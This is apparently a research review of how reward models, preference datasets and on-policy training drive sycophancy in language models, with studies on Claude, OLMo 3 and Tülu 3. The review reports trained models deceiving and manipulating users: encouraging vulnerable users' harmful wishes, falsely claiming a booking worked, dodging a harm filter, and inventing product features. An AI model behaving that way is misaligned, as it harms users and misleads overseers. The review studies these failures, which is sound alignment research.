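The study also used Claude 2's reward model for best-of-N selection, choosing among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Choosing from more answers reduced both answer sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy. Mimicry sycophancy therefore increased during training with this reward model but decreased when the same reward model was used to select answers.

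Papadatos and Freedman found a similar mismatch with public models in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They had OpenChat-3.5 comment on poems and used each of two reward models to pick the best of N comments. Selecting with UltraRM, which learned from human and synthetic preferences, increased feedback sycophancy as N rose to 32, while selecting with Starling-RM, which learned only from synthetic preferences, reduced it. Yet Starling-LM, which other researchers had made by training OpenChat-3.5 against Starling-RM, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5.

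| Reward model | Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's | Feedback | Rose | Rose |
| Claude 2's | Answer | Fell | No rise reported |
| Claude 2's | Mimicry | Fell | Rose |
| Older 52-billion-parameter model | Feedback | – | Rose |
| Older 52-billion-parameter model | Answer | – | Rose |
| Older 52-billion-parameter model | Mimicry | – | No clear trend |
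| UltraRM | Feedback, on poems | Rose | – |
| Starling-RM | Feedback, on poems | Fell | Slightly higher |

The Starling mismatch may be due to chance. The comparison between Starling-LM and OpenChat-3.5 used 100 poems, so each model's score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For Claude 2, best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning started from different models. Reinforcement learning can also carry habits from one kind of prompt to another, while selection treats each prompt separately. Selection also optimizes only mildly, since choosing the best of 32 answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most log 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5 nats. A fall in sycophancy under best-of-N is therefore poor evidence that a full training run would not increase it.

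A fall in sycophancy also doesn't mean that the reward model is free of any pull toward agreement. Sharma and colleagues compared Claude 2's reward model with the same model given a request for truthful answers before each conversation. Selection with the unprompted model consistently gave more sycophantic answers than selection with the prompted one, even on the tests where the unprompted model reduced sycophancy. On those tests, the unprompted model did favor accuracy, but less than it could have.

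### Well-written agreement

A reward model also has to score agreeing answers that are better written than any in its training data. To test Claude 2's reward model on such answers, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote a bare correction of each. They then sampled 4,096 agreeing answers per misconception from a model and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model preferred this answer to the bare correction 95 percent of the time.

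Much of that preference may be for detail, since the bare corrections gave no explanation. Corrections that explained the user's error usually beat the agreeing answers, but on the hardest misconceptions (those that Claude 2 considered most likely to be true), the agreeing answer still won 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained corrections overall, but became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. New labels from such raters would therefore help least on the hardest misconceptions, where the reward model most needs correcting.

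In a further test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception, and had the reward model choose among them. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the chosen answers were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth would still have chosen sycophantic answers about 25 percent of the time, because the model never wrote a truthful answer to a quarter of these misconceptions.

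### Predicting the direction from the lean

Shapira and colleagues tested directly whether the reward's lean toward or against agreement determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. Their prompts were factual questions in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by instructing the same model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

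The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward favored agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others.

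Part of this result is nearly automatic, because selection picks whatever the reward model scores highest. It is still informative, since the lean was measured on answers that other models had written under instructions, yet its sign predicted what happened when a new model answered normally. A developer could therefore learn something about the direction of training from answers written for the purpose, before the policy produces any of its own.

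The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain. An instruction to support the user probably also makes an answer warmer and more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or tone, so some of the measured preference may be for that style rather than for sycophancy. A few prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one example, the user asks for the model's favorite color and guesses blue, so there is no mistake for the model to agree with.

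Shapira and colleagues compared two public models, one fine-tuned on example answers and the other trained further from it with PPO. The PPO model was more sycophantic, even though the rewards they had measured did not favor agreement on most prompts. The theory allows for this because it gives most weight to prompts on which the starting model is undecided, and the reward could favor agreement on those. But the researchers did not train the PPO model themselves, and the reward used to train it may have favored agreement more or less than the ones they measured.

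### Growth under a judge's rubric

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the most controlled training experiment on this question, changing the reward while holding the model, prompts and algorithm constant. A language model, a common substitute for human raters, graded the answers against a written rubric.

The researchers started from a catalog of 3,602 values that AI systems express in real conversations. They picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed especially likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but some of them still defined the value in terms of agreement. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, a second rubric rewarded its opposite. The researchers call the two versions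 emphasized and suppressed.

For each rubric, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO for 1,000 steps. The 30,823 prompts came from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, but the model wrote the answers and the judge scored them, so the original raters' choices were not used. They then tested each model on about 3,300 messages designed to invite agreement, using a grader that never saw the rubric. The gap below is the average result under the emphasized rubrics minus the average under the suppressed ones.

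| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) | Gap in agreeability (0 to 6 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 250 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 | 0.17 |

The gap was positive for all 20 values by step 250 and again at step 1,000. If the rubrics made no difference, all 20 gaps would be positive only about once in a million tries. The effect is therefore real for these values, although each individual gap is noisy, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The largest gaps were 6.0 points for supportiveness, 4.7 for narrative integrity and 4.0 for social harmony.

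The effect is also small. At step 1,000, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time under the emphasized rubrics, 36.9 percent under the suppressed ones, and 37.9 percent under a neutral judge. Only about 2 points of the 2.95-point difference between the emphasized and suppressed rubrics come from emphasizing the value, and the rest comes from rewarding its opposite. The odds of inappropriate agreement were 1.13 times as high under the emphasized rubrics as under the suppressed ones. By comparison, a single round multiplied the odds by 2.72 in the worked example of repeated optimization, where raters chose agreement 55 percent of the time.

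After the first few steps, the gap widened by about a quarter of a point per 100 steps, with no clear acceleration. A fixed reward would produce this pattern without a self-reinforcing loop. The gap was still growing when training stopped, so 2.95 points is not an upper limit for these rubrics.

The researchers chose the 20 values to make the effect easy to see, so the result does not measure how often it happens by accident. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. So rewarding an admirable quality does not generally produce sycophancy, and the effect depends on whether the rubric equates that quality with agreement. The study also used only one small model and one algorithm, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn against reading the result as an estimate for deployed systems.

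This is good evidence that on-policy training can amplify a bias in the reward, but it is not evidence that an audit of preference data would miss that bias, since the bias came from the rubrics and some of them stated it explicitly.

### Feedback from a susceptible minority

The rubrics applied the same standard to every user, but real users differ, and a model that can tell them apart may learn to be sycophantic only toward some of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

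In each round, the latest model talked with simulated users, another language model produced their ratings, and the researchers updated the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. They covered four settings:

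| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | A good short-term experience after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks |
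| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |

Political agreement was already common before training and became more so. In the therapy setting, the safety-trained model at first behaved almost entirely appropriately and rarely or never wrote harmful answers, yet they appeared within a few rounds, faster than one might expect. Williams and colleagues suggest that training amplified small differences among the model's early, acceptable answers. An answer that sympathizes a little more with the user's wish gets a slightly better rating, becomes more common, and makes a still more sympathetic answer likely in the next round. A low starting rate of outright agreement may therefore protect less than the idealized calculation implies if intermediate answers also earn a higher reward.

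The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users rated encouragement highly, while other users preferred sound advice. The susceptible users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while behaving properly with everyone else. It did so even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

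This would barely change an average over all users. If the model encouraged every susceptible user and nobody else, this would affect only 2 conversations in 100. A random sample of 300 would contain about six such conversations, and a standard test set whose prompts lack the distinguishing cues might contain none.

Standard tests mostly missed the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues ran two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy benchmarks and a toxicity benchmark on the trained models. Scores often stayed about the same even when every user in training had been susceptible. When 2 percent of therapy users were susceptible, scores did not differ from the starting model's. This surprised the researchers, because the harmful behavior carried over to related topics and often to other settings. But the sycophancy benchmarks test for answer changes and biased feedback, and a model can learn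 to encourage a harmful wish without becoming more likely to do either.

The researchers mixed fixed preference data from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, into every training round, using up to 75 percent fixed data in some runs. Benchmark scores improved, but harmful behavior in the therapy setting hardly fell. Even an entirely accurate audit of those datasets could have missed the harmful incentive, because it came from the new ratings.

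Filtering worked better in some settings. GPT-4o-mini checked each conversation and removed those it considered harmful, which often reduced harmful behavior. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped claiming false successes and instead steered users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers designed their ratings to reward bad behavior. The result concerns a strong preference for such behavior among certain users, not a slight one among all of them, and the therapy users probably reacted more uniformly than real people would. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can't tailor its behavior to each of them. Raters who write their own prompts are an exception, since their messages reveal something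 about them. Within these limits, the result held for other starting models, including Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and early tests with a different training method gave similar results.

### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares the online run with offline training on the same judgments, so they do not show whether sycophancy appears only because training was on-policy. No published study appears to compare the sycophancy that results from training a model both ways with the same data and judge.

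Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, come closest to this kind of experiment. They collected 11,000 comparisons for each of three advice tasks from a simulated judge, Llama-3.1-70B. They trained some models with PPO against a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and others with DPO directly on the comparisons. In the main task, a chatbot helps a customer choose a product whose features only the chatbot can see. When the judge rated each conversation immediately, PPO steadily raised satisfaction while the value of the purchases fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

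When the judge first saw a simulated outcome of the purchase, satisfaction and value rose together. Liang and colleagues also tested the models on general benchmarks, one of which includes sycophancy, and training on immediate ratings made the overall results worse than the starting model's. But they designed the study to compare immediate ratings with ratings given in hindsight, and did not match the PPO and DPO runs for how far they had moved from the starting model. (A personal blog post, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, does compare online and offline methods using the same 3,074 pairs, but for removing sycophancy.)

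A direct test would need several arms that share a starting model, prompts, loss function and penalty, and change one thing at a time.

| Arm | Who writes the answers | Who labels them | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Other models, once | Raters | Starting model |
| Fixed data, relabeled | Other models, once | Reward model | Starting model |
| Own answers, once | Starting model | Reward model | Starting model |
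| Own answers, refreshed | Latest policy | Reward model | Starting model |
| Moving reference | Latest policy | Reward model | Last checkpoint |
| Fresh labels | Latest policy | Raters, every round | Starting model |
| No lean | Latest policy | Reward model with the lean removed | Starting model |

The reward model learns from the raters' comparisons in the fixed data. A large model could replace the raters, as in the comparison by Tang and colleagues, to keep the experiment affordable and the raters' true bias toward agreement known. The experimenters would first have to measure and remove any bias for or against agreement that the large model already had. They would then add 0.2 to its score for any answer that endorses a user's mistake, so that it picks the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time when two answers are otherwise equal.

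The loss should be the same in every arm because it can affect sycophancy by itself. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, imitating only the preferred answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. DPO can be used for every arm in the table. GRPO could be too, since *Humanline* (2025) describes an offline version that treats each fixed pair as a group of two answers.

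Experiments should compare the arms at equal KL divergence from the starting model, estimated from each policy's own answers. Matching divergence is not enough, because agreement can change a lot with very little divergence. Raising agreement from 5 to 12.5 percent requires only about 0.04, and raising it from 5 to 89 percent requires 2.3. Song and colleagues' summarization policies had moved by 49 or more. Two runs could therefore have the same total divergence even if one run's came from longer answers and the other's came partly from more agreement. It would be better to plot sycophancy against divergence throughout each run, measure divergence separately on prompts where the user is mistaken, and report answer quality as well.

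The experimenters should record the audit's verdict before any training and repeat the experiment on perhaps ten datasets from the same raters. One dataset isn't enough because the audit and the reward model depend on the same sample. If agreement happens to win only 98 of 200 mixed pairs, the audit finds no bias toward agreement, but those pairs don't train the reward model to favor agreement either. The reward model could still learn to do so from other pairs, such as those in which the user is right and agreement should win. Comparing several datasets would show whether the audit's result predicts sycophancy after training, or whether datasets that pass lead to as much sycophancy as those that fail.

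**Measuring sycophancy.** Before training and after every round, experimenters should run separate tests on each model for agreement with a false claim, giving in to pushback and validation of bad conduct. They should also include prompts on which the user is right, since a model that contradicts everyone would appear less sycophantic on the other tests. They should not rely only on counting changed answers, because *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this count mixes how far a user's claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its answer, and that post-training changes firmness far more. For questions with known answers, experimenters can separate the two by recording the log-odds of the correct answer with and without the user's claim. Because of Williams and colleagues' result, they should also break down scores by any cue in the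 prompts that could reveal which users reward agreement.

About 220 test prompts per arm would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between agreement rates of 5 and 12.5 percent. Detecting a 3-point difference near 38 percent, as in the rubric experiment, would take about 4,100 prompts per arm. Each arm also needs several training runs with different random seeds to measure how much results vary between runs, because extra prompts only make the measurement of a single trained model more precise.

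If the fixed-data arm became as sycophantic as the refreshed arm at the same distance, on-policy training would not be necessary for the effect. If only the refreshed arms became sycophantic, the relabeled and own-answers arms would show whether the cause was the reward model's labels, the source of the answers or the refreshing itself. If sycophancy rose only with a moving reference, that would suggest accumulated optimization was the cause. If new labels removed the sycophancy in the fresh-label arm, the reward model had extrapolated poorly to answers unlike those in its data. If the sycophancy persisted there, the raters' own lean toward agreement would be the likelier cause. If sycophancy rose as much in the arm without a lean, something other than the reward's preference for agreement would have to be the cause.

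## Open models trained largely on fixed comparison pairs

A single offline run that makes a model more sycophantic disproves the strong reading of the claim, that only on-policy training does this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* documents such a run in a released model, OLMo 3. The Allen Institute for AI, which developed the model, published the training data and a checkpoint from every stage, so outsiders can measure what each stage changed. The 7-billion-parameter chat version was fine-tuned on example answers, then trained with one round of DPO on fixed pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning. In the DPO round, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers under pushback rose from 12.5 to 31.6 percent.

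### How the developers made the pairs

The DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. For nearly half of them, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer. The larger model's answer was automatically labeled as preferred, without anyone comparing the two. The developers call this delta learning. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 open models.

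Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the judged pairs at first worked no better than an older dataset, probably because nearly all the models in the pool were good and the two answers hardly differed. The developers then included answers from weak models in every set and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Preference training on both kinds of pairs raised the average score on a group of benchmarks from 51.9 to 60.4. The developers therefore had good reason to make the two answers in each pair as unequal as possible.

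They also ran a static audit of answer length. Preferred answers were often hundreds of tokens longer than rejected ones, so they capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs.

### Swapping the labels

The researchers measured sycophancy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, taken from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." None of the objections named another answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong option, averaged over the 11 objections. During the DPO stage, the rate rose for ten objections and stayed at zero for the other. After DPO, it ranged from 0 to 92 percent depending on the objection.

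The researchers then retrained the model on parts of the data. The delta-learning pairs alone raised the rate from 12.5 to 38 percent (the paper's text gives 35), and the judged pairs alone raised it to 21 percent. OLMo 3 wrote none of the answers in the delta-learning pairs, so on-policy sampling can't explain that increase.

When they swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's answer always won, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Both runs used the same prompts, answers and loss, so the difference must come from which answer the labels favored. The swapped run also lowered the model's accuracy on the full MMLU test from 56 to 39 percent, although part of this fall came from long answers that hit the length limit before naming an option. The model still switched 82 percent of the time when the user named a specific wrong option, so it had not become generally immune to pressure.

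The result isn't specific to DPO. Six other training objectives that push a model toward preferred answers and away from rejected ones each took the rate to at least 32 percent. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone took it to 21 percent.

### What the student learns from two teachers

The researchers explain the effect through the reward that the labels imply. Suppose teacher C writes every preferred answer and teacher R every rejected one. Given two unlabeled answers, y₁ and y₂, the probability that C wrote y₁ is

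P = σ( log[p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁)] − log[p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂)] )

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that each teacher would write answer y. This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)) as the reward. The labels therefore reward whatever C does more often than R, whether or not anyone wanted it. Qwen3-32B gave way to the objections 13.6 percent of the time and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6 percent, so the implied reward for giving way is about log 22.5, or 3.1. The leans toward agreement in the human comparisons discussed earlier were around 0.2 to 0.3.

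The formula may also explain why the student gave way far more often than either teacher. DPO moves the student in the direction of the difference between the teachers, and nothing stops it when it reaches the preferred teacher's rate.

To test the idea, the researchers generated new answers with nine teacher models from three families and trained a student on each of 15 teacher pairings. They then compared each student's sycophancy with the logarithm of the ratio of its two teachers' sycophancy rates. This log-ratio accounted for most of the variation among students (R² = 0.76).

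That figure depends heavily on one teacher. Qwen3-0.6B appears in six of the pairings listed in the paper, and these have the three highest and three lowest log-ratios. Without them, the paper's own numbers give an R² of only about 0.18 across the ten that remain. Some of those ten support the explanation and others do not:

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | Log-ratio of the teachers' rates | Student's rate (12.5% before DPO) |
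|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | +3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | −3.1 | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | +0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 7B | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | +0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 24.5% |

In most of the pairings, the larger teacher is also the more sycophantic one, so the student could be learning something else that comes with size. In OLMo 2, the smaller model is the more sycophantic one, and preferring its answers raised the student's sycophancy rate, as the sycophancy explanation predicts. But Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B have nearly equal rates, and the student's rate still changed by 18 points depending on which one the labels favored. Preferring the larger model's answers raised it, even though that model was slightly less sycophantic. The label swap shows that the choice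 of teachers matters, but it is less certain how much of the effect comes from the teachers' own sycophancy and how much from other differences between strong and weak models.

### An audit that pointed the other way

An auditor who searched this dataset for examples of a model giving in to a user would find almost none. Only 4 percent of the pairs are multi-turn conversations. A keyword search, with the results checked by a model, found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In those, the user typically asks the model to update something it had missed, and both answers comply.

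The researchers also looked for a more general preference for agreement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each answer endorsed the user's stance, on a scale from 0 to 1, without telling it which answer was preferred. Preferred answers averaged 0.501 and rejected ones 0.511, a difference of −0.010. The mixed pairs lean much further in the same direction:

| Truth of the user's stance | Pairs in which exactly one answer agrees | Share of those pairs that the agreeing answer won |
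|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

These labels look nearly ideal because they favor agreement when the user is right and correction when the user is wrong. The last row has 3,761 pairs, which gave the audit ample statistical power, and a team relying on it would have expected less sycophancy after training. The audit therefore produced a false negative even without any on-policy training, and larger samples or finer slices of the same measure would not have prevented it.

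In the audit, the rejected answers agreed with false stances far more than the preferred ones did, averaging 0.60 against 0.23. Much of that gap probably reflects small models accepting a false premise without noticing it. Yet Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of them, hardly ever changed its answer when a user merely objected. The same teacher thus showed more of one form of sycophancy and less of another, and OLMo 3 seems to have inherited both differences. Yang and colleagues found that, on open-ended requests for advice, the share of OLMo 3's answers that accepted the user's framing fell from 89.5 to 81.1 percent in the DPO stage. On posts from people whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, it fell from 87.7 to 70.5 percent. The audit was roughly right in predicting how the model would treat a user's premise, but wrong about whether it would give way under pushback, which the audit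 had no direct way to measure.

### Why the signal is spread across the dataset

The researchers tested whether a few thousand bad examples had caused the rise by using probe-based attribution to find and remove them. They recorded the model's internal activations on the sycophancy test before and after DPO and calculated the direction of the change. For each training pair, they measured how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched that direction, then removed the pairs that matched best. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although removing 30,000 had eliminated 63 percent of a different unwanted behavior in the work that introduced the method. This check requires the finished model, so a team could not have run it before training.

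A second method scored pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure would raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. With OLMo 3's training settings, the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs produced no more sycophancy than 25,000 random ones. With more aggressive settings, the difference was under 3 points. The method did work on an older collection of preference data, Tülu 2.5, so it can find such pairs when they are there to be found. (The researchers had to choose the instruction with care. Telling the model that it was "extremely sycophantic" hardly affected how often it changed its answers.)

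These results fit the explanation that nearly every pair carries a little of the signal. Each pair shows how a large model and a small one write on some unrelated task. The parameters that produce those differences on a coding request also affect what the model does when a user objects. A single pair provides almost no information about that behavior, but a slight push in a consistent direction accumulates over many pairs. As an invented example, if each pair moved the model toward giving way by one hundredth of the random variation between pairs, the total push would equal one standard deviation of the accumulated noise over 10,000 pairs and 3.5 standard deviations over 125,000.

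The measured rates rose with the amount of data in much this way. Students trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs gave way 14 percent of the time after 10,000 pairs, 27 percent after 50,000 and 33 percent after 100,000. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the released DPO model. This weakens the filtering result a little, because removing 60,000 pairs from a dataset of 260,000 still leaves far more than 75,000. The test rules out a small set of pairs as the cause, but some pairs may still matter more than others.

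### Other tests of the same checkpoints

Yang and colleagues also measured OLMo 3, along with Tülu 3 (an earlier Allen Institute model) and SmolLM3 (a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face). They reached a very different conclusion, that preference training is mostly not the cause of sycophancy. It raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, and the average rise in those four was 4.2 percentage points. The first two rows of the table come from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, and the rest are Yang and colleagues' results for two of the models.

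| Test | OLMo 3: before DPO | After DPO | Final | Tülu 3: before DPO | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way to a bare objection | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Gives way when the user names a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| Gives way to a rebuttal that argues for a wrong answer | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
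| Sides with the user's opinion | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (average of four measures) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because OLMo 3's preference stage looks worst in both. Three of the four increases that Yang and colleagues found were in OLMo 3, whose scores rose on all of their tests, and the fourth was in Tülu 3's opinion score. SmolLM3's scores did not rise on any test.

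Much of the remaining difference comes from what the user says. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always proposed a specific wrong answer, sometimes backed by an invented expert or citation. OLMo 3 was already very susceptible to such rebuttals before DPO. On the multiple-choice version of the test, it switched to a wrong answer 97.5 percent of the time, which left almost no room for an increase. A bare objection puts less pressure on the model, and the rate started low enough for a doubling to show.

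Averaging hides other changes. On the rebuttal test, OLMo 3's rate rose by 6.6 points for math questions during DPO and fell by 4.5 points for medical ones. On posts where the forum had found fault, it became 14 points more likely to validate the poster's feelings and 18 points more likely to avoid direct guidance, but 17 points less likely to accept the poster's framing. The social sycophancy average includes the change in validation but not the other two.

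Yang and colleagues also emphasize the share of the final score that was already present before preference training, which was at least 85 percent in all nine comparisons. The same calculation gives 38 percent for OLMo 3's response to bare objections. The share also depends on the baseline. A model that ignored the user would side with them half of the time on the opinion test, so 50 percent is neutral. Before DPO, OLMo 3 already had 85 percent of its final score on this test, but 68 percent of its final excess over 50 percent.

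Their evidence from training data is harder to interpret. The datasets that most strongly activated their sycophancy direction all contained example answers from the earlier fine-tuning stage, but for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 the top-scoring sets were math word problems about invented people. In a typical one, a farmer called Mr. Johnson weighs his cows. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring data tends to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track a friendly, personal style rather than deference. The direction was also least effective for steering OLMo 3, where strengthening it at the layer they used for scoring barely raised sycophancy in open-ended answers.

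### Deference in the prompt and giving way in conversation

Researchers have also disagreed about whether models are sycophantic before any post-training (the fine-tuning and preference stages together). *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* attributes much of this disagreement to two behaviors with different origins. The study covers 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, each starting with a base model trained only to predict text. It measures the probability each checkpoint gives to each multiple-choice option, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question.

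The researchers define the gap as the difference in log-probability between the model's own answer and the one the user suggests, and the push as the amount by which the user's claim reduces that gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. If a base model has a gap of 2 and a claim pushes it by 3, it changes its answer. If post-training raises the gap to 6 and the push to 4, the model keeps its answer, although the claim influences it more than before. In the checkpoints studied, post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice 2 to 20 times as large. A test that counts changed answers would often record the effect of this larger lead as a fall in sycophancy.

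Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, so post-training did not create the deference, though it changed how far the claims moved the model. Base models also ranked speakers sensibly, giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is usually wrong. The final model ranked the two claims in the same order as its base model in 196 of 200 comparisons.

When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave way more often than its base model at equal levels of certainty. Models gave way much more often when the user named an alternative. Saying "I think the answer is X" before the question changed between 12 and 52 percent of the post-trained models' correct answers, and saying it after the model had answered changed between 61 and 100 percent. Several of the models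 gave up confident answers almost as often as uncertain ones, so they were complying with the user rather than weighing evidence.

The opinion test includes the user's view in the prompt, so a base model can already score well above neutral on it, as all three of Yang and colleagues' base models did (71 to 72 percent). The bare objection tests the behavior that post-training adds, but the preference stage is not consistently responsible for that behavior. In the OLMo 2 lineage, the rate of giving way to a bare objection rose at every stage of post-training. In Tülu 3, it was highest after fine-tuning on example answers, and DPO lowered it. Ettinger and colleagues describe the same general method of collecting judged pairs for both models, so the method alone doesn't determine whether the rate rises or falls.

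*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), a much larger survey, also found that sycophancy rose in some model lineages and fell in others. It tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages on short moral scenarios. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict themselves, then measured how much more often the model abandoned it after an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. Between the base and final models, this difference typically moved about 11 percentage points up or down. In OLMo 3, it rose from 24 to 59 points before post-training began, within 2,000 steps of instruction-like data entering the training mix. The chat version's post-training then lowered it slightly.

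That seems to contradict the doubling during DPO, but the comparisons differ. Huang and Cai start from the base model rather than the fine-tuned one, their main measure uses a stated opinion rather than a bare objection, and the researchers supplied the verdict being challenged. A model may be less likely to abandon a factual answer it generated than a moral verdict it was given.

### Stages that used the model's own answers

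Three stages in the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines did include on-policy data. Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a pool of models that included the one being trained, although its answers stayed fixed during training. The effect of this stage on sycophancy varied by test, which suggests that on-policy answers do not reliably increase it. Tülu 3 became 7 points more likely to side with the user's opinion, mostly because of philosophical questions, but it became less likely to give way on each of the three pushback tests. Its social sycophancy hardly changed.

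One experiment roughly compares partly on-policy pairs with fully off-policy ones. Starting from the same fine-tuned Tülu 3 model and using the same prompts, the researchers replaced the original answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. The official, partly on-policy pairs had lowered the rate at which the model gave way to a bare objection from 11.4 to 7 percent, while the fully off-policy Qwen pairs raised it to 27 percent. The comparison is rough because the pairs also differed in how the preferred answer was chosen and in how far apart the answers were in quality. A GPT model judged the original pairs, whereas the larger model's answer always won in the Qwen pairs, where the quality gap was far wider.

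Between OLMo 3's DPO checkpoint and the final model, its tendency to side with the user's opinion rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. The odds more than tripled, whereas DPO had multiplied them by only 1.15. The increase was largest for politics (75 to 93 percent) and also clear for questions about language research and philosophy. This final stage was on-policy training with at least part of the reward coming from a language model judge, the setting in which a small lean toward agreement could grow. Ettinger and colleagues trained the chat model on a mixture of general chat, math and code, following the recipe for their reasoning model, in which a language model judges the chat answers. Both stage studies label the stage as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but mechanical checks did not supply all the scores.

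There is no direct evidence that it did. Neither study measured whether the judge favored answers that match the user's views, and nobody has published a sycophancy test of a model trained without the chat prompts at this stage. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, fell from 43.3 to 40.9 during the stage, while its math scores rose sharply, so chat rewards may not have been the main influence. Training to follow instructions precisely could also make a model more willing to pick one of two offered positions. Because the opinion test discards answers that take no clear side, this could change the score by changing which answers count, even if the model became no more deferential.

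The other tests show little evidence of a general rise in sycophancy. The rate of giving way to a bare objection rose from 31.6 to 33 percent, barely more than the measurement error. Social sycophancy fell by a point. Giving way to rebuttals rose by 4 points, all of it on math questions. If the judge rewarded agreement, it apparently rewarded agreement with opinions rather than giving way to objections, which is plausible if few of its prompts contained pushback.

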